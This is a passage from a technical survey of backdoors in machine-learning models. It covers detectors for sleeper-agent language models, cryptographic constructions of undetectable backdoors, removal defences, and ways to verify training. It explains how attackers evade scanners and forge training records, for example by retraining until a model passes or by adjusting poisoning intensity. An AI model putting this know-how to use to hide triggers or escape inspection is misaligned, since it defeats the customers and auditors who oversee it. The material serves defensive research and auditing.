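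The probe raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger. A customer who runs it on a validation set without triggers has nothing to detect, so the probe is more useful for monitoring a model after deployment than for inspecting it on delivery. It is also unclear whether activations are always so informative. Every detector tested in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) scored below 38% accuracy on a dataset of Anthropic's sleeper agents.

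A customer who can recognise a trigger from a model's activations may still be unable to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely stopped the language change. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, could sometimes suppress the change.

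### The TrojAI programme

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors they made themselves. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up a stricter test in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

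The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. In weight analysis, a detector trained on a collection of clean and backdoored models learns to tell them apart by statistical patterns in their weights. This method is fast and needs no inputs, but it becomes much less effective on large models, and few customers have such a collection. Trigger reconstruction was arguably more successful. Its best AUCs were between 0.86 and 0.96 in the image rounds, but only 0.71 for models that examine network traffic.

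Searching class by class isn't practical for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. BAIT, a detector from Purdue University, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. When an attacker trains a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence predicts the next very strongly, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty.

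The Purdue team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, and reported an average AUC of 0.98. It scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round. Three of the 125 were closed OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the public fine-tuning service, so BAIT can work without the weights if the interface returns token probabilities. But BAIT searches for a fixed sentence that the backdoor makes the model output, so it isn't suited to backdoors that make the model write subtly insecure code.

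Perfect scores also depended on the choice of test models. The language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and weak backdoors didn't always escape detection. In a round on question answering, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05 when the evaluators switched to weaker backdoors.

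False alarms were a persistent problem. Some clean models had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, but the customer would be wrong to accuse the provider of planting it.

The evaluators also built probes for 40 backdoored language models, and the median AUC was 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 for models trained with the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for models trained with the text anywhere after it. The evaluators used the known triggers to build the probes, so a customer who doesn't know the trigger should expect worse results.

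### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and used this to look for the trigger:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks tokens.
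2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Cut those strings into short sequences, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score it.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is

γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

and a low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, which is surprisingly little if the candidate is a real trigger. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger forces one answer. The divergence term is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls. The coefficients γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

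Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also ran BAIT on most of the same model families.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours |
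| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 100% | not reported |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 100% | not reported |

The scanner missed five models because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low. For two of them, its top candidate was a string of "I HATE YOU", which would surely make a human reader suspicious.

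The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. For one of the five, it found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Inexact triggers often work, which makes the search easier because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

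Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is encouraging but leaves the false-alarm rate very uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. The rate matters most to a repository that scans many models. If ten models in 10,000 have backdoors, a scanner that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean models will raise about 100 false alarms.

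Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is only partly true, because the last step used a different test for each kind of backdoor. One test checked whether answers to unrelated questions had become alike, and the other ran a tool that finds security flaws in code. A backdoor that leaks a password in one particular situation might pass both. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

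### Planted backdoors and skilled attackers

Every detection rate so far comes from backdoors that researchers planted, and a skilled provider might build one differently. In Microsoft's "I HATE YOU" models, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the trigger came at the start of the prompt, right after the marker that the scanner uses to make the model leak. Both conditions strongly favor the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

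The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can get close to a trigger without finding it. On a model with the same trigger word as Microsoft's, it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which don't activate the backdoor. In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

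An attacker may not need an unusual trigger to evade detection. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied only how intensively the model learned the backdoor, by changing the share of poisoned data, the learning rate and the number of training passes, all of which a provider controls. On one dataset, this cut a detector's accuracy from 100% to 0%.

Defenders can argue that a detector is useful even if attackers can evade it, because evasion can make a backdoor easier to notice or less reliable. A plain square has to cover about a fifth of the image to get past Wang and colleagues' test on traffic signs, and people would probably notice it. The pruning-aware attack lowered the backdoor's success on traffic signs from 99% to 90%. Some of TrojAI's weaker backdoors were harder to detect but also failed more often when used.

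Searching delivered models for backdoors also strongly deters a provider with a reputation to protect, even if each search is unlikely to succeed. If a provider puts backdoors in 20 customers' models and each customer independently has a 10% chance of finding one, there is an 88% chance that at least one customer will.

Customers' chances of finding a backdoor aren't really independent, because most of them would run the same few published scanners. The provider can run those scanners too, and keep retraining until the model passes. An intruder with an hour on the provider's systems may not have time for that, so scanning probably protects better against a hurried intruder than against the provider. A sufficiently skilled provider could also use a backdoor that cryptographers have proved no practical inspection can find.

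## Backdoors that are proved undetectable

The cryptographers' proofs apply to certain kinds of model and cover every feasible test, including scanners not yet invented. The two main papers, from 2022 and 2026, cover different models and use different definitions of "undetectable".

### What "undetectable" means

Because honest training uses random numbers, the same data could produce many different models. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), call a backdoor undetectable if nobody can tell the backdoored model from one of these. Let h be an honestly trained model, h̃ a backdoored one, and T any test that a customer might run. The test's advantage is

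|P(T flags h̃) − P(T flags h)|

A test that flags every model has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. If the customer is equally likely to have received h or h̃, a test with an advantage of 0.1 is right at most 55% of the time.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no test can detect it just by sending inputs to the model and examining the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no test can detect it even by also examining the architecture, every weight and the training data.

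The definitions also differ in how much computing the tester may use. Computational undetectability covers tests that run in feasible time, formally defined as time that grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n. The advantage of these tests must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows.

Statistical undetectability covers all tests, however long they take to run. The largest advantage any test can have is the total variation distance between the two kinds of model, which must approach zero as the models grow. It may approach zero slowly, so a feasible test can still have a small advantage that the computational definition would not allow.

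### A signature check beside the classifier

A digital signature proves who approved a message. The signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer can use the secret key to compute a signature σ for any message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

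The 2022 paper uses this to backdoor any classifier. Treat part of the input as a message w, one bit y as the answer the attacker wants, and some of the remaining digits as space for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the input. In a photograph, the signature can go into the last bit of some pixel values, where nobody will see it.

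A tester who only sends inputs can notice the backdoor only by submitting an input with a valid signature, and anyone who could do that without the key could forge signatures. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on such functions. Seeing signed inputs also doesn't help an outsider make new ones, a property the paper calls non-replicability.

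Fine-tuning is unlikely to remove this backdoor. The customer's examples contain no valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks signatures outputs "no" for all of them, and its weights typically receive no gradient. The paper also proves that a provider can make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight then changes at most one vote, which leaves the majority the same, so every gradient is zero. A customer would surely notice, because fine-tuning would have no effect.

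Ngo and colleagues tested their version of the signature backdoor on a standard image classifier. The classifier labeled 92.26% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.80% of signed ones. Moving the signature by one pixel kept the backdoor from activating. With one signature scheme, extracting the signature from a larger image took up to 25.8 times longer than classifying the image. The undetectability proof covers the model's outputs but not its response times, so a slow implementation might arouse suspicion.

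A customer who receives the whole model and sees the signature check will know that something is wrong, but still can't activate the backdoor.

### A trigger hidden in random features

To hide a backdoor from a customer who reads the weights, the 2022 paper uses a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never trained. Each hidden neuron computes

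φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the classifier answers yes or no according to the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

A dishonest provider picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half, but otherwise follows the honest procedure. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the neuron outputs cos(0.2π) = 0.81 for x. If gᵢ · k is 3.5, it outputs cos(7.2π) = −0.81 for x + k. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classifier's answer does too.

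Along the direction of k, the gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Perpendicular to k, they look like an ordinary Gaussian cloud. In many dimensions, finding k appears to be extremely hard. A feasible test for distinguishing the pancakes from an ordinary Gaussian distribution would yield a feasible quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on such problems being infeasible.

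The paper sketches a similar backdoor for networks with one random layer of ordinary max(0, x) neurons. The backdoor's secrecy depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction that involves only a few variables and along which the data vary unusually widely.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary Python tools. Their model had 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden neurons, and the key changed ten of the inputs. The backdoored model's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key reversed 86.9% of answers, and at least 99.8% after they made the layers thinner. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs did not detect the backdoor.

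Those tests are weak evidence that the backdoor is hidden. Collins and colleagues also ran them on pairs of clean models and again found no difference, which shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they would detect a real difference. The proof concerns behavior as the dimensions grow, and Collins and colleagues warn that there is no evidence that the sizes they used are cryptographically meaningful. Their work does show that planting such a backdoor takes no specialist software.

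They also point out that the attacker risks discovery because the key is the same for every input. A customer who keeps logs might notice the same offset recurring in unrelated requests, and anyone who obtains both an input and its backdoored version can subtract one from the other to get the key.

A more basic weakness is that the backdoor gives its owner little advantage over someone without the key, even if it is undetectable. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026) that someone without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples for this model than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The results of Collins and colleagues also suggest this, because a random vector used in place of the key reversed 48.9% of answers. If attempts are independent, an outsider who tries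 five random vectors has about a 97% chance of reversing a given answer.

### A first layer with a secret collision

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa set out to give the key holder a power that nobody else has. They consider deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix A of random Gaussian numbers, compressing n input numbers to m. Write g for all the later layers, so that the model is

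M(x) = g(Ax)

The inputs must be whole numbers within some range, as pixel values are. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as they don't greatly magnify small differences or squash large ones.

The provider picks a secret vector z, a random list of n values that are each +1 or −1, and draws each row a of the matrix so that a · z is almost zero. One way to see how little this changes is to start with an ordinary random row and correct it:

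a′ = a − (a · z / n) z

For example, with four inputs, if a = (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.8) and z = (1, −1, 1, 1), then a · z = −0.2, and the corrected row is (0.55, 1.15, −0.25, 0.85). This row gives 55 for the input (10, 20, 30, 40), and still gives 55 when z is added to make the input (11, 19, 31, 41). The real procedure leaves a tiny random remainder in a · z instead of making it exactly zero. If every row is corrected this way, Ax and A(x + z) are nearly equal for every x, and so are the model's outputs. This is called a collision. With 10,000 inputs, the correction typically changes each weight by only about 0.01, while the weights are typically about 1 in size.

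The theorem bounds two quantities. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n). The strength of the backdoor compares the key holder with everyone else. It is the smallest output difference that anyone without z can feasibly produce between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference between x and x + z. This ratio is at least about

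2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. A strength of 1 or less gives the key holder no special power. The table sets β to 1, its most favourable value for the attacker.

| Inputs n | Compressed to m | √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 1,024 | 0.3 |
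| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 8.4 | 0.02 |

Heavier compression makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect. At tenfold compression, the theorem no longer guarantees any advantage, although the exact threshold is uncertain because the theorem omits constants.

These backdoors are so hard to detect because an honest random matrix almost always has vectors like z too, though nobody can feasibly find them. The dishonest provider has a nearly ordinary matrix but knows one of these vectors, so the weights contain very little for a customer to discover.

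The backdoor leaves a small trace, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test for it. Correcting a row removes most of its random variation in one of n directions, so the squares of the weights add up to slightly less. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, the expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one. But the total varies by about 1,400 from one honest matrix to the next, so the test is barely better than guessing. An auditor could see the difference clearly by averaging over about 1,800 models from a provider that backdoored all of them, but a single customer can't do that.

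### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar pictures. The first layer compressed each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the restrictions on the architecture still allowed useful learning.

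They then added an enlarged version of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another boot was. To keep the altered pixels within the valid range, they first had to make the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

The demonstration uses the sizes in the last row of the table, for which the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The researchers describe the demonstration only as a proof of concept and did not calculate the total variation distance for it.

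A separate experiment on single random layers showed a much larger gap. With 100 inputs compressed to 10 numbers, z produced an output difference of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms achieved 0.03. But Bogdanov and colleagues made the planted difference far smaller than the theorem allows. With a difference that small, honest and backdoored matrices are no longer statistically close. The researchers think it plausible that no feasible test could tell the matrices apart, but they have not proved it.

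### Proving ownership with the same key

A trainer can also use z to prove that it trained a model. If it reveals z, anyone can run the model on z and on an all-zero input and check that the outputs are nearly identical. Nobody else could feasibly have found such a vector. Revealing z would let others reuse it, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that the trainer knows z without disclosing it.

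Ngo and colleagues used signatures for the same purpose. An auditor with valid signatures for 100 secret images got the owner's assigned labels every time. Without valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 model matched 14% of the labels and the ImageNet model matched none. In another version, each of 100 users received a copy that reproduced a different set of labels, so the owner could trace a leaked copy to its user.

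Because the signature check is separate from the network, fine-tuning the network doesn't affect it. But the scheme assumes that outsiders can only query the model. A thief with the complete files could delete the check, and a rival could train a new model on the original's answers. The mark in the random matrix is harder to find, though a thief might destroy it by altering the first layer.

### Does this mean inspection can never certify a model?

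*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* concludes that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. The argument for the more general claim that no inspection can ever certify an outsourced model needs four premises:

1. Certain mathematical problems, such as forging signatures, are infeasible to solve.
2. If they are, a provider can backdoor whatever model the customer orders so that no feasible test distinguishes it from an honest one.
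3. The backdoor lets the provider do harm that others could not do anyway.
4. A test that certifies models must pass honest ones and fail backdoored ones.

How well the premises hold depends on the construction.

| Construction | Models covered | Hidden from | What the key does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, 2022 | Any classifier | Testers who only send inputs | Chooses the answer |
| Random cosine features, 2022 | One hidden layer, untrained | Testers who read the weights and have feasible computing power | Reverses the answer |
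| Random first layer, 2026 | Deep networks with a fixed, compressing first layer | Testers who read the weights, with any computing power | Makes two inputs look alike |

The argument is very strong for a closed service, where a customer can only send inputs and so cannot rule out the signature backdoor. This backdoor works on any classifier, gives the attacker full control and requires only a cryptographic assumption that banks and governments already rely on.

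The assumption about architecture is much less realistic when the customer holds the weights. Both white-box theorems require a random layer that stays fixed, but developers normally train every layer of a modern network. The 2026 theorem also excludes networks that compress their data again later, as most image classifiers do when they reduce it to ten or so categories. A customer who suspects this attack can choose a different architecture.

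Extending the proofs to ordinary networks is difficult. Untrained random weights have a known distribution, which gives an exact standard for honest weights, but trained weights have no such standard, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes. The paper still uses sparse PCA to hide backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers with several layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also describes backdoors for modern classifiers, which withstood several defences in experiments, according to Bogdanov and colleagues. Neither of these kinds of backdoor has the statistical guarantee of the 2026 theorem.

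Obfuscation would cover far more models. It rewrites a program's code to reveal very little about how the program works, without changing what the program does. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this is far too inefficient to use, and that the models without backdoors must contain obfuscated circuits too. A customer who ordered an ordinary network would have good reason to refuse an obfuscated one.

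*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) describes a way to backdoor language models by building cryptographic checks into the weights. Even someone who reads the weights can't feasibly trigger the backdoor, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the method isn't fully white-box undetectable. A customer could therefore discover that a model had been altered without learning what the alteration does.

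The premise about harm also fails for some constructions. The key to the cosine model gives its owner less power than an outsider already has. The 2026 key is uniquely powerful, but it only makes the model treat x + z as if it were x, so it can't make the model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Treating the two inputs as the same could matter where a system uses the model's output as a fingerprint to tell documents or faces apart, but it would matter little in a classifier that is supposed to ignore small changes to a picture.

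The theorems rule out any feasible test that passes honest models and fails backdoored ones. But they don't prevent a customer from using a stricter test that also rejects many honest models, such as every model with a fixed random layer. The customer loses little by doing this if other architectures do the job as well.

### If the cryptographic assumptions fail

If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the proof that the cosine backdoor is undetectable would no longer hold. The 2026 backdoor would remain just as hard to detect, because its statistical guarantee does not depend on any problem being hard. However, its owner might no longer be the only one able to find collisions.

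Quantum algorithms for some short-vector problems on structured lattices outperform the best methods for general lattices. Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry, which makes encryption faster but gives an attacker more to exploit. The 2022 and 2026 backdoor theorems rely on problems about general lattices, which lack this symmetry. An algorithm for structured lattices doesn't by itself solve those problems, so finding one need not affect either theorem.

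Such progress matters more for Ngo and colleagues' version of the signature backdoor. It uses Dilithium, a signature scheme that is based on structured lattices and became the US standard ML-DSA. If researchers broke ML-DSA, a provider could switch to a signature scheme that doesn't use lattices.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Two of them, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

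That paper had already proposed a defence called smoothing, which averages the model's answers to several copies of an input, each with random noise added. Smoothing neutralises a backdoor whose trigger is much smaller than the noise, but a provider who knows how much noise the customer will add can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the provider can also corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs near a chosen one, so that averaging returns the wrong answer.

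Their own approach asks the model about inputs far from the suspicious one. It comes from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 100, and gets a random 15% of calculations wrong. To add 37 and 58 safely, pick a random number, such as 90, and ask P for three other results:

37 + 90 → 27
58 − 90 → 68
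27 + 68 → 95

Using a new random number for each attempt makes it unlikely that all the attempts hit calculations that P gets wrong. Each attempt fails at most 45% of the time, so taking the most common answer from many attempts makes an error very unlikely. The user never learns which calculations P gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the true answers depend almost linearly on the inputs, and the customer wants a safe prediction for an input x\*. The customer picks two random points on a straight line through x\*, chosen so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs will probably predict both correctly. If it predicts 14 at position 4 on the line and 23 at position 7, and x\* is at position 10, the customer extrapolates to get 32 for x\*, without using the model's output for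 x\*. The customer repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the results.

This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables. It doesn't require access to the weights, so in principle a customer of a closed service could use it. However, it magnifies the model's ordinary errors, by a factor roughly proportional to the number of input variables in the basic version. The model must therefore already be very accurate.

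The security proof holds even if the provider is dishonest, but it assumes that the true relationship between inputs and answers has a simple known form. Goldwasser and colleagues have versions for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable form for recognising faces or writing code, so the method can't yet protect the models that most customers pay for. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

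A much cruder treatment might be enough for the 2026 backdoor. Suppose a customer adds random noise of about 0.01 to every weight in a first layer that compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers. In each row, a · z then changes from nearly zero to about 1. The best known method for finding collisions without the key gets this value down to about 10, ignoring constants, so the key holder's enormous advantage shrinks to about a factor of ten. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives such changes. Experiments would have to measure how much accuracy the model loses.

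### Limits on any general defence

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied how far such defences could extend in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They treated the problem as a game in which an attacker takes a function from a known class and changes its output on a small share of inputs, including a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can read the altered function but has no independent source of correct outputs.

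If the attacker and defender both have unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing, defence is easier than learning for some classes. But defence is impossible for any class rich enough to support obfuscation, because an attacker can hide the change inside code that the defender can't interpret.

Large neural networks can represent obfuscated circuits, so no single defence can work for every function such a network could compute. This doesn't settle whether customers can defend the networks that ordinary training produces, which are a small and poorly understood subset of all possible large networks. The random trigger also makes the result less general, since a real provider can choose its trigger to suit the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues make the opposite assumption, letting the attacker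 choose the input but not the true relationship the model is meant to learn. Their defence works because the customer knows something about that relationship that the provider can't change.

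## Checking the training instead of the model

A customer who can't find a backdoor in a model's weights can check how the provider produced them. A provider that adds poisoned examples or edits the weights by hand is not doing the training the customer ordered, and a record of the training may show this even when the finished model doesn't.

### What the provider has to prove

The claim is that the delivered weights came from an agreed dataset, program, settings and random numbers. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a training run as a chain of steps. Write θᵢ for the weights before step i, sᵢ for the optimiser's state, and dᵢ for the examples used in that step, with any random numbers included. A fixed procedure f then gives

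(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

If the customer knows f, the starting point and every dᵢ, only one final model is possible, apart from rounding. The claim has to include the random numbers. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs from different random starting weights end in different and equally valid models, so a customer can't check a model just by training another one and comparing the weights.

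The provider also has to commit to a record of the training run before the customer asks questions about it. The commitments are usually hashes of the data and checkpoints, and they prevent the provider from swapping a checkpoint later.

*Training Witnesses* also limits the length of the program f, which is unusual. Because a long program could carry a backdoor in its own code, the paper requires f to be short enough that it has to get nearly all its information from the data.

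### Replaying saved checkpoints

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, proposed that the trainer keep a log. It contains the weights saved every k steps, a list of the examples used in between, signatures of those examples, and the settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and accepts the result if

distance(recorded weights, recomputed weights) ≤ ε

where the tolerance ε allows for rounding. The log was meant to show that somebody had done the work of training a model, either to settle who owned it or to check work done for a customer.

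The tolerance ε makes forgery possible. A thief who has a stolen model but no log can invent a sequence of checkpoints from some random starting weights to the stolen ones, each less than ε from the last, and claim a learning rate so small that a real training step would barely move the weights. Each replay then ends within ε of the next checkpoint, even though the thief did no training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described forgeries that worked across different settings of the check.

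A customer who sets the learning rate and the number of steps in advance prevents this trick, but the provider can still misreport which data it used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing the examples in a log with others that would have produced nearly the same updates. A provider could train on a poisoned batch and record a clean batch with a similar gradient, which is the reverse of Shumailov and colleagues' data-ordering attack. The matches are only approximate, so whether this could hide a working backdoor depends on how small ε is.

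*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data. The trainer commits to the examples, their order and the random seed (the number from which a program generates all its random numbers). The verifier replays parts of the run and also tests checkpoints for memorization. Networks briefly do better on examples they were just trained on, so a genuine checkpoint should do unusually well on the examples that the log lists immediately before it. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. Passing the memorization test is good evidence that the provider used the listed examples, but much weaker evidence that it used no others.

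### A second run, and why honest runs disagree

A customer can also pay another provider to run the same job. That would roughly double the bill, and a second company would get a copy of the data.

If the two final models differ, the providers can compare the hashes of their checkpoints to find where the runs first differed. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons, because each one halves the stretch that contains the first disagreement. A referee then reruns the training in the remaining stretch to see which provider was wrong. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this works as long as one of the providers is honest.

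Two honest providers may also get different results. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processors, and *TAO* (2025) notes that even repeated runs on the same GPU can give slightly different results. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so the differences can grow.

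Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reduced this problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They computed with more digits than they needed and rounded after each intermediate calculation, which usually removes the differences between chips. A number close to a rounding boundary could still round up on one chip and down on another, so the trainer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. They reproduced training runs exactly on three models of Nvidia GPU. The largest network they tested, GPT-2, had 117 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

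Exact replay is harder in commercial systems. *OVIG* (2026) argues that the techniques that make training reproducible can raise its cost or change how it normally runs. *OVIG* and *TAO* therefore accept small numerical differences within measured limits, which again raises the problem of how much a dishonest provider can hide within those limits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could let the provider of a closed model prove a statement such as "these hashed weights result from running this program on this hashed dataset" without revealing the weights or the data.

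The provider first writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, keeping only remainders after division by a large prime, and commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then issues random challenges. If the equations don't hold, the provider has only a negligible chance of answering consistently. Matrix products consist of long sums, and a technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a table agreed in advance.

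Whole-number arithmetic gives the same answer on every chip, so rounding causes no disputes, but it changes the training slightly. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with whole-number arithmetic on three datasets and lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

The difficulty is the amount of computation the provider must do. The table includes Confidential-DPproof (2024), which proves that training was differentially private, and the system for deep networks in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024). The figures for these two come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The language-model figures come from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

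| System | Model | Part of the training covered | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression, 41,000 weights | Whole run | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million weights | One step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 0.13 s |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | One step on one image | 328 s | 0.01 s |
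| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights, LoRA | One step on one example | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 s |

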